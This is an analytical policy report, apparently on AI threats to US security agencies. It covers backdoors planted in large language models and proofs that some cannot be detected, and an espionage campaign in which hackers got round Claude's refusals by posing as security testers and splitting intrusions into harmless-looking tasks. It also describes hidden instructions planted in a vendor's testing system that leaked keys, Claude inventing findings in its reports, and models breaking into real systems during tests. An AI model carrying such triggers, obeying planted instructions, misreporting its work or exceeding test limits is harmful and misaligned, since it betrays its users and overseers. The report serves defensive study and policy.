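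Most of these experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones. An exception is a contest that the trading firm Jane Street launched in February 2026. The firm planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, according to *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*. zxsimon writes in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that contestants received the full weights and a service for querying the models and reading their internal activity.

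Three people fully solved the first of three backdoored models in a Jane Street challenge, but nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two, according to tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. The first model's backdoor made it work out the next board when it was given a starting board from the Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid.

Tushard had also found that the same model wrote a login program that checked passwords insecurely when its standing instructions included "Current year: 2025." With 2026, or without the colon, the program was secure. This closely resembles the backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*, but it was not the one Jane Street had planted. An agency that found such a quirk in a Chinese model would find it very hard to tell whether anyone had put it there.

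| Test | Did testers need the weights? | Largest model (parameters) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI's language-model round | Yes | About 7 billion | Best detectors perfect on strong backdoors, but as bad as guessing on some weaker ones |
| Microsoft's scanner | Yes | 14 billion | Found 36 of 41 backdoors with fixed replies |
| Lamerton and Roger's audits | No | 32 billion | Found nothing without the beneficiary's name |
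| ToxScreen | Yes | 70 billion | Found triggers that were already on the list |
| AuditBench | Not for the best tools | 70 billion | 58% success with ten guesses |
| Jane Street's contest | Supplied to contestants | 671 billion | One of three backdoors fully solved |

The contestants were volunteers, and many could not have run such a large model themselves. An intelligence agency has more computers and time, and may have better methods that it keeps secret.

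### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Better methods will not find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient test, meaning roughly any test a computer could finish in a reasonable time. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret key, which lets it change the last digits of a requested amount so that the model approves the loan.

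The first construction works for any such model if the bank can test it only by giving it inputs. The company adds a hidden check for a valid digital signature in the input. Only someone with the signing key can produce a valid signature, so the bank cannot find an input on which the altered model and the original differ. Someone who could read the model's code and weights might notice the check.

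The second construction is more alarming, because it defeats even a tester who has the weights and the training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure on genuine data and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. No efficient test can then distinguish the altered model from a clean one.

The first proof assumes that forging digital signatures is too hard to do quickly. The second assumes the same about problems such as finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Most cryptographers believe both assumptions.

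There are better reasons to doubt that the theorem describes real attacks. Goldwasser and colleagues proved the second result for two simple kinds of model that sort inputs into categories, not for large language models. The attacker also has to control the training, which a spy who only plants text on the web does not. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that this kind of data poisoning would probably leave detectable traces. And although they proved that undetectable backdoors exist, an attacker who fine-tunes a model in the usual way won't necessarily produce one.

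The theorem is harder to dismiss when the suspect is the developer, who controls the training. In 2024 Andis Draguns and colleagues showed how to build a cryptographic check into the layers of a language model so that even a defender with the weights could not work out what triggers the hidden behaviour.

### Securing the process instead

If tests cannot prove that a model has no hidden behaviour, an agency can ask for evidence about how the developer made it. Each measure stops only some attacks.

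| Measure | What it would have caught | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Signed fingerprint of the weights | Mithril Security's altered model, if users had checked it against the original | Anything planted before the developer signed |
| Signed and logged training data | False content placed on expired web domains after someone compiled the dataset | Pliny's text, which was already on the public web when DeepSeek collected it |
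| Signed code and reproducible training | An insider's secret extra round of fine-tuning | Poison in the approved data, which a second run would learn too |
| Vetted staff and approval by two people | Many attempts by one employee acting alone | Outsiders, and insiders who work together |

In 2024, ByteDance sued a former intern, alleging that he had sabotaged its model training by altering code. Requiring a second person to approve every code change might prevent such sabotage. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend keeping tamper-proof logs of these changes.

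In reproducible training, a second team repeats the run with the same data, code and random numbers, then compares the results. A full repeat costs as much as the original. It may also give slightly different weights, because thousands of chips do not always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding errors. It is cheaper to save the model at intervals and repeat a random sample of the stages. If a run has 1,000 stages and someone tampered with 100 of them, repeating 20 would catch it about 88% of the time. If they tampered with only one, the chance would be 2%. The second team should therefore always repeat the final stages, when a short round of fine-tuning could plant a backdoor. To stop Goldwasser's second attack, the customer would also have to supply the random numbers, or make sure that the developer did not choose them.

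Checking a model's training data can reveal tampering that questioning the model misses. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model read samples of their training data, and it identified poisoned examples that had produced a loyalty the auditors could not find. It became less accurate as the poisoned examples became rarer. The poisoned data that made models admire Ronald Reagan passed every data filter, so data checks are not sufficient on their own.

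All of this depends on a developer that is honest or lets inspectors in. An American supplier can agree to it in a contract, but a contract doesn't help when the developer itself is under suspicion. For Chinese models, an agency therefore has to rely on testing, which is the weaker of the two approaches.

### What the government has to do

NSPM-11 made the defence secretary, acting through the director of the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence responsible for the standard testing methods it required by 3 October 2026. According to the White House text, the methods must cover "conformity verification and sustainment of high-security AI systems". This presumably means checking that a system meets its requirements and still meets them after updates. The text does not mention backdoors by name.

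The deadline was for submitting the methods to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, who are to review them before publication "where appropriate". Some may be classified, so outsiders may never see the most useful parts. Secrecy is a reasonable precaution, because an attacker who knew the exact tests could design a backdoor to pass them, but it also makes it harder for independent researchers to discover that a test does not work. The memorandum also asks for plans for a national security AI "test range", if Congress provides the money.

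The government has made some related work public. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that in August the NSA took a key role in a new voluntary programme for testing companies' models. The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies had joined. In October the NSA announced guidance with CAISSI and other agencies on preparing for and managing AI incidents (NSA, 2026). The guidance would help an agency respond to a backdoor that had been triggered, but it does not provide a standard way to look for one.

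Whatever methods testers use, they should have to report which kinds of backdoor their search could find, because the same clean result can reduce the risk by very different amounts. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 2% chance that a model has a backdoor. If a scan would catch 88% of all the backdoors an attacker might use, a clean result reduces the chance to about 0.25%. If only a quarter of those backdoors are of a kind the scan can find, and it catches 88% of that quarter, a clean result reduces the chance only to about 1.6%.

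NIST says CAISI is responsible for searching foreign models for backdoors. The centre can download the weights of open Chinese models, so it can use any method that needs them, but the models' size makes this difficult. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, roughly 70 times as many as the largest model in Microsoft's tests.

Published methods are unlikely (perhaps a 25% chance) to find a backdoor that a capable state had carefully hidden in a model of that size. This is a low-confidence estimate because it depends heavily on one contest with three large models. A much better source of evidence would be a blind test in which CAISI's evaluators searched large models, some clean and some with backdoors planted by another agency.

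## Hacking speeded up by AI

In this threat path, attackers use AI to hack any computer, even one that doesn't run AI. There is more public evidence for this path than for most of the others, because AI companies can watch what hackers do with the models they host. In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign in which its own model did most of the work, and blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

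### Speed, scale and new ability

AI can make an intrusion faster, let the same number of hackers attack more targets, or let them do something they could not do before. Each calls for a different response. An agency can meet faster attacks by reacting faster. Attacks on more targets mainly hurt organisations that hackers used to ignore because they were not worth the effort. New abilities are the most serious, since they may defeat precautions that used to work.

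The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to improve mainly the speed and scale of hacking. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it says AI is unlikely to change attackers' basic goals but highly likely to help them work faster and more efficiently. Whether an ability is new depends on who has it. Finding an unknown flaw in a security product is routine for a large intelligence service but would be new for most students.

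Faster hacking threatens government AI because stealing a model, altering one or poisoning a closed document store often starts with an ordinary break-in. In the earlier invented example of an altered model, doubling the chance of gaining access would raise the chance that the whole attack succeeds from 1% to 2%. The attacker would still need an alteration that worked and passed the agency's tests, and skill at breaking into networks does little to help with that.

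Criminals have already used AI to attack AI companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes a Russian-speaking hacker who planted hidden instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which caused it to reveal the vendor's digital keys to several companies' models. The hacker then tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. None of the attempts reached it. An intelligence service with the same aim would have more people and could take more time.

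### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means four or five, the hackers got into about one in seven of the organisations.

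The hackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to ordinary security tools, most of them free. They told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing clients' defences. Their software also divided each intrusion into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

A person chose each target. Claude then surveyed the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, checked whether it could exploit them and wrote a report. If the person approved, Claude broke in, collected passwords and worked out what each one opened. It also sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People decided when to attack, whether to use the stolen passwords and which data to keep. Anthropic saw signs that the group later handed its access to other teams.

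Two examples in the report show how little time this took the people involved.

| Task | Claude's time | Human's time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and using a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Extracting and sorting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

An operator who spends ten minutes on a four-hour job could in principle supervise 24 such jobs at once.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the number, speed and pattern of its requests. Although this is a fair measure of how much work Claude did, it is a poor measure of how much control Claude had, because people still made the most important decisions.

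In its reports to the hackers, Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and presented public information as a critical discovery. The hackers had to check everything, which used up some of the time they had saved. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though they are probably a smaller one with the models of late 2026.

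The campaign is good evidence that AI lets hackers work faster and at a larger scale, but weaker evidence that it gives them new abilities. The hackers relied mostly on standard tools, and a well-funded state group could have done the same work with more staff.

### The critics' complaint

Many security researchers were unconvinced. The report names no victims and gives no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as network addresses and file fingerprints) that companies usually publish after an attack. Without these details, other defenders could not search their own networks for the group or check who it was. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much cooperation from models that often refused or stalled other people. Anthropic also corrected its first announcement, which said that the AI had made thousands of requests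 per second, when it had made thousands in all, often several per second. The company also had something to gain, because the report ends by urging security teams to use AI for defence.

Anthropic said in the report that it had notified the authorities and, where appropriate, the affected organisations. Both could act on details that the public never saw. Publishing indicators might not have helped others much, because honest testers use the same free tools and hackers often change addresses. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a warning issued on 5 December, lists about 100 addresses but cautions that harmless services may now be using some of them.

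This is a reasonable answer about the missing addresses, but it does not support the attribution. The report calls the group Chinese and state-sponsored without explaining how Anthropic knows. MITRE's catalogue lists the group as having a "likely China nexus", and Anthropic's own report of September 2026 refers to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". The link to the Chinese state is therefore likely but not established. The claim that AI can do most of the work in an intrusion is now much easier to believe, because several other groups have since worked the same way.

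### AI-aided attacks in 2026

State hackers had used chatbots for years, but in a modest way. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI said that two Chinese state groups had used OpenAI's models for tasks such as research, translation and fixing code. In October 2025 OpenAI found that hackers were still mostly adding AI to familiar methods to work faster.

In May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift among hackers from early experiments with AI to using it on an "industrial" scale. It reported that a criminal group had used AI to write a working attack on a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The attack got around the second login step in a popular administration tool, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). The group planned to use it on many victims at once, but its own errors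 probably spoiled the plan, and the maker has fixed the flaw.

Google's September edition reports that some groups had moved on from questioning chatbots to building systems that carry out large parts of an intrusion. *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Chinese hackers had put AI on the networks they broke into, which helped them stay hidden. Google's November edition says that activity by AI agents has crossed "a significant threshold".

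#### The students in Changsha

Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese-speaking group, probably based in the city of Changsha, that used Claude to search for zero-days around the clock. Two members were undergraduates. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking. Their agents examined the software of network devices, suggested possible flaws, wrote attacks and tested them on copies in a laboratory. They found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month, which seems to be a new ability for people at that stage of their careers.

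The group targeted about 50 organisations. It took students' personal data from an education company and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. It also ran 13 agents that collected public material on a schedule, some of it from US military and government websites. Another program summarised and scored the results in the style of an intelligence report.

Anthropic calls this espionage but does not say that the Chinese state directed it. It also says that the group's hands-on hacking was only against victims in China. That is odd for a foreign intelligence operation and hard to reconcile with the Southeast Asian records. The students may have been practising, or building up a stock of attacks to sell. Lin's testimony about contractors shows that Chinese hackers sometimes break in on their own initiative and find a government customer afterwards.

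#### Russian spies and criminals

In the most extensive case in the September report, a group that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian espionage group, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its agents checked whether security products could detect its malicious software and rewrote the software until it went undetected. Defenders used to gain weeks or months by learning to recognise an attacker's tools, and this method could reduce that to hours. Microsoft had described another of the group's methods, an attack through hotel Wi-Fi, in July.

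Criminals have gained at least as much from AI. Hackers linked to ShinyHunters, a gang that steals data and demands payment, took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026). AI agents did nearly all of the work. Anthropic concludes that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. This makes it harder to attribute attacks to China, because investigators used to treat advanced methods as a sign of a state.

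#### The autumn rise

According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The attackers mostly used free programs written for authorised security tests, combined with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The most popular program was ARTEX, which had reportedly been used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

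The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses these attackers exploited, and said the programs gave a typical attacker no new capability. The programs were faster, cheaper and more thorough than a person, but noisy, so defenders could detect them easily. Good ordinary security would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that by 3 November officials had still not seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. This is compatible with the later finding, because AI can play a part in many more attacks without the total rising as quickly. The NCSC sounded more alarmed in early December, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). But that warning is about the progress of the leading models, while the November finding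 was about the cheap tools attackers were already using.

On 5 December the FBI warned that hackers had been using AI against several critical sectors worldwide since at least October, including government and law enforcement. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) points out that the FBI named no victims, culprits or countries. Earlier that week CISA said that it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools, including some on federal civilian agencies. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), although The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) calls the tools autonomous.

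ThreatRoundup also reports that ARTEX was no longer available on the code-sharing site GitHub after 8 October. A count of ARTEX control pages visible on the internet between June and late November found 8,427, and 7,596 of them first appeared after 8 October. Some belong to researchers, but the free program's removal from GitHub clearly did not stop people from using it.

| Activity | Reported by | Blamed on |
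|---|---|---|
| Campaign against about 30 organisations, 2025 | Anthropic | A Chinese state-sponsored group |
| AI placed on breached networks | Google | Chinese hackers |
| Automated search for zero-days in Changsha | Anthropic | Chinese-speaking operators, with no state named |
| Espionage in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Anthropic | A group linked to the Russian state |
| AI-written attack on a zero-day | Google | Criminals |
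| Mass theft of login tokens | Anthropic | Criminals linked to ShinyHunters |
| ARTEX attacks since the summer | FBI | Criminals and unnamed state-sponsored groups |

Nobody has publicly blamed China for the attacks in the December warning, but the warning came a day after the New York Times reported on the CIA and FBI intrusions, so people may connect the two.

### Did an AI break into America's classified systems?

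On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that an AI tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and US Cyber Command. The tool was Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model for finding flaws in software.

The best public source is an Associated Press report, carried by KIRO 7 as *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). An anonymous US official confirmed that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems. The official said the model found certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. The official's account is much weaker than Warner's claim. The NSA and Anthropic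 declined to comment.

When Security Affairs repeated the story, its headline, *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*, presented Senator Warner's second-hand remark as fact. The Associated Press reports that he was speaking to the Banking Committee, but the Security Affairs article places the remark at an Intelligence Committee hearing, apparently because The Economist had mentioned his position on that committee.

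The Next Web (2026) does not endorse the "more colourful account" but says that nobody disputes the underlying ability. More than 100 security experts wrote in a letter to the administration that the Mythos models are "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good". If they are right, the test result reflects the state of the systems as much as Mythos's ability.

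The public record omits important facts, including how many systems were tested, how many of the flaws were serious and, most importantly, whether Mythos started inside or outside the networks. Classified networks have no direct connection to the internet, so the testers presumably ran the model inside them or gave it a copy of the networks' software. A Chinese hacker would first have to break in. The test is therefore good evidence that an intruder with such a model could find weaknesses quickly once inside, but very weak evidence that anyone could break in from abroad.

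### How evaluators measure hacking ability

One common measure of AI hacking ability is the time horizon. Evaluators record how long skilled people take to complete various hacking tasks, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, the time horizon would grow from one hour to eight hours in two years. Mythos and other newer models have probably exceeded that pace.

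Evaluators usually measure time horizons on separate puzzles, so they also build simulated networks in which a model has to complete a whole intrusion. In April 2026 the institute reported that an early version of Mythos had completed a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. Small improvements in reliability at each step can greatly raise the success rate of an attack this long. If the steps are independent, a model that completes each one 96% of the time would finish about 27% of its attempts (0.96³²), and a model that completes each one 99% of the time would finish about 72%.

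The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. This is a serious limitation because the NCSC found that noise is the main weakness of the AI tools criminals use.

Some tests have reached real networks by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in hours, while a human would have needed weeks, according to sources quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). OpenAI reportedly noticed only after someone had notified the FBI. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. Most of the models got in by basic means, such as exposed passwords.

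Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. It also set up a voluntary scheme in which the government can examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. A secret benchmark can use realistic copies of government networks, and developers cannot train their models to pass it. But outsiders cannot check the results, and Warner's remark shows the problems that can arise when the public learns about a secret test from a single sentence.

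### Chinese open-weight models as hacking tools

The Chinese hackers in the 2025 case used Claude, an American model, even though its maker, Anthropic, could see what they were doing and cut them off. They presumably thought Claude was worth the risk because it was better than any model they could run themselves.

That advantage has shrunk. In CAISI's tests, the best Chinese open-weight models were only months behind in general ability. The gap may be wider in hacking, because the joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3 well behind. But a lag of months gives little protection, because many organisations leave known flaws unfixed for longer than that. Hackers who used GLM-5.2 would not need to pose as security testers, as long as they did not state a malicious purpose.

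No company monitors what people do with an open-weight model on their own machines. Anthropic discovered the 2025 campaign only because the hackers' requests passed through its servers. If Chinese hackers move to Chinese models, American companies may disclose fewer attacks even as the number of attacks grows. Their reports are therefore likely to cover a shrinking share of Chinese hacking, and a year with few reports is not good evidence that there were few attacks.

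### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. Anthropic gives a vetted group of organisations access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, and The Next Web says the model has found thousands of zero-days in major operating systems and browsers. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. In November the head of the NCSC said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that Linux developers had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

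A software fix doesn't protect an agency until the agency installs it, and publishing the fix helps attackers, who can compare the old and new software to find the flaw. As an invented example, if an agency takes 14 days to install each fix and attackers need ten days to turn the fix into an attack, the agency is exposed for four days. If AI lets attackers do it in one day, the agency is exposed for 13. More fixes and faster attackers could therefore leave an agency that installs fixes slowly worse off, even though the software is getting safer.

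Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that AI will help attackers more than defenders, at least for now, because defenders cannot use it as freely. If an attacker's agent makes a mistake, the attacker usually loses one attempt, but a mistake by a defender's agent could shut down the system it protects.

The FBI's December warning recommends that organisations automatically cancel stolen passwords and isolate affected computers, then have people review what happened. This makes sense when an intruder moves faster than a security team can respond. But a false alarm could cut off a headquarters during a crisis, and an enemy might trigger one on purpose. A military network probably needs to exempt essential systems.

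Like the six agencies' guidance on agents, the FBI's warning calls for human approval before an AI tool that reads outside material can make payments or change records.

Defenders also need access to the best models, and US policy has sometimes limited that access. In mid-June 2026 the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by switching them off for every customer. The security experts' letter asked the administration to lift the order, arguing that it took good defensive tools away while America's adversaries were advancing quickly. This argument is persuasive for companies that protect American networks, but weaker when outsiders could misuse a model at once.

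Anthropic and Google both sell AI for defence, so their warnings about AI attacks also advertise their products. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents its threat findings and its Gemini-based defences on the same page. The NCSC and the FBI, which do not have this commercial interest, report the same trend.

### Assessment by the four links

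AI makes it easier to break into networks because an agent can keep checking every exposed system for old weaknesses. This probably helps China less than it helps a small criminal gang, since the Chinese hacking groups Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon got into American networks without any known help from AI. China's main gain is in labour. If AI does 80 to 90% of the work, 100 hackers could in theory do the work of 500 to 1,000, although time spent checking the AI's false reports would reduce that.

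The *mechanism* works against real targets, and at least one company has attributed a case to the Chinese state. The evidence for this link is stronger here than in any other threat path that directly affects government systems.

Most AI-run attacks are still noisy, so an alert agency has a good chance of limiting their *survival*. The Russian group's self-repairing malware and the Chinese hackers' use of AI inside breached networks suggest that such attacks will become quieter. Their *effect* depends on what the hackers reach. An AI agent on a closed network can't contact a hosted model, but an intruder could bring in a small open-weight model.

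Chinese state hackers will almost certainly (perhaps 97%) use AI agents in attempts to break into US national security agencies or their contractors in the next year. Confidence in this is high, because they have the tools and a record of similar attacks. There is a roughly even chance (perhaps 50%) that at least one such intrusion will seriously harm US national security. Confidence in that figure is low, because governments keep most damage assessments secret. Much of the harm would probably happen without AI, because China was already good at hacking. The 50% estimate should rise if investigators find agents that work undetected for months inside a government network, and fall if agencies learn to install urgent security fixes within a day or two.
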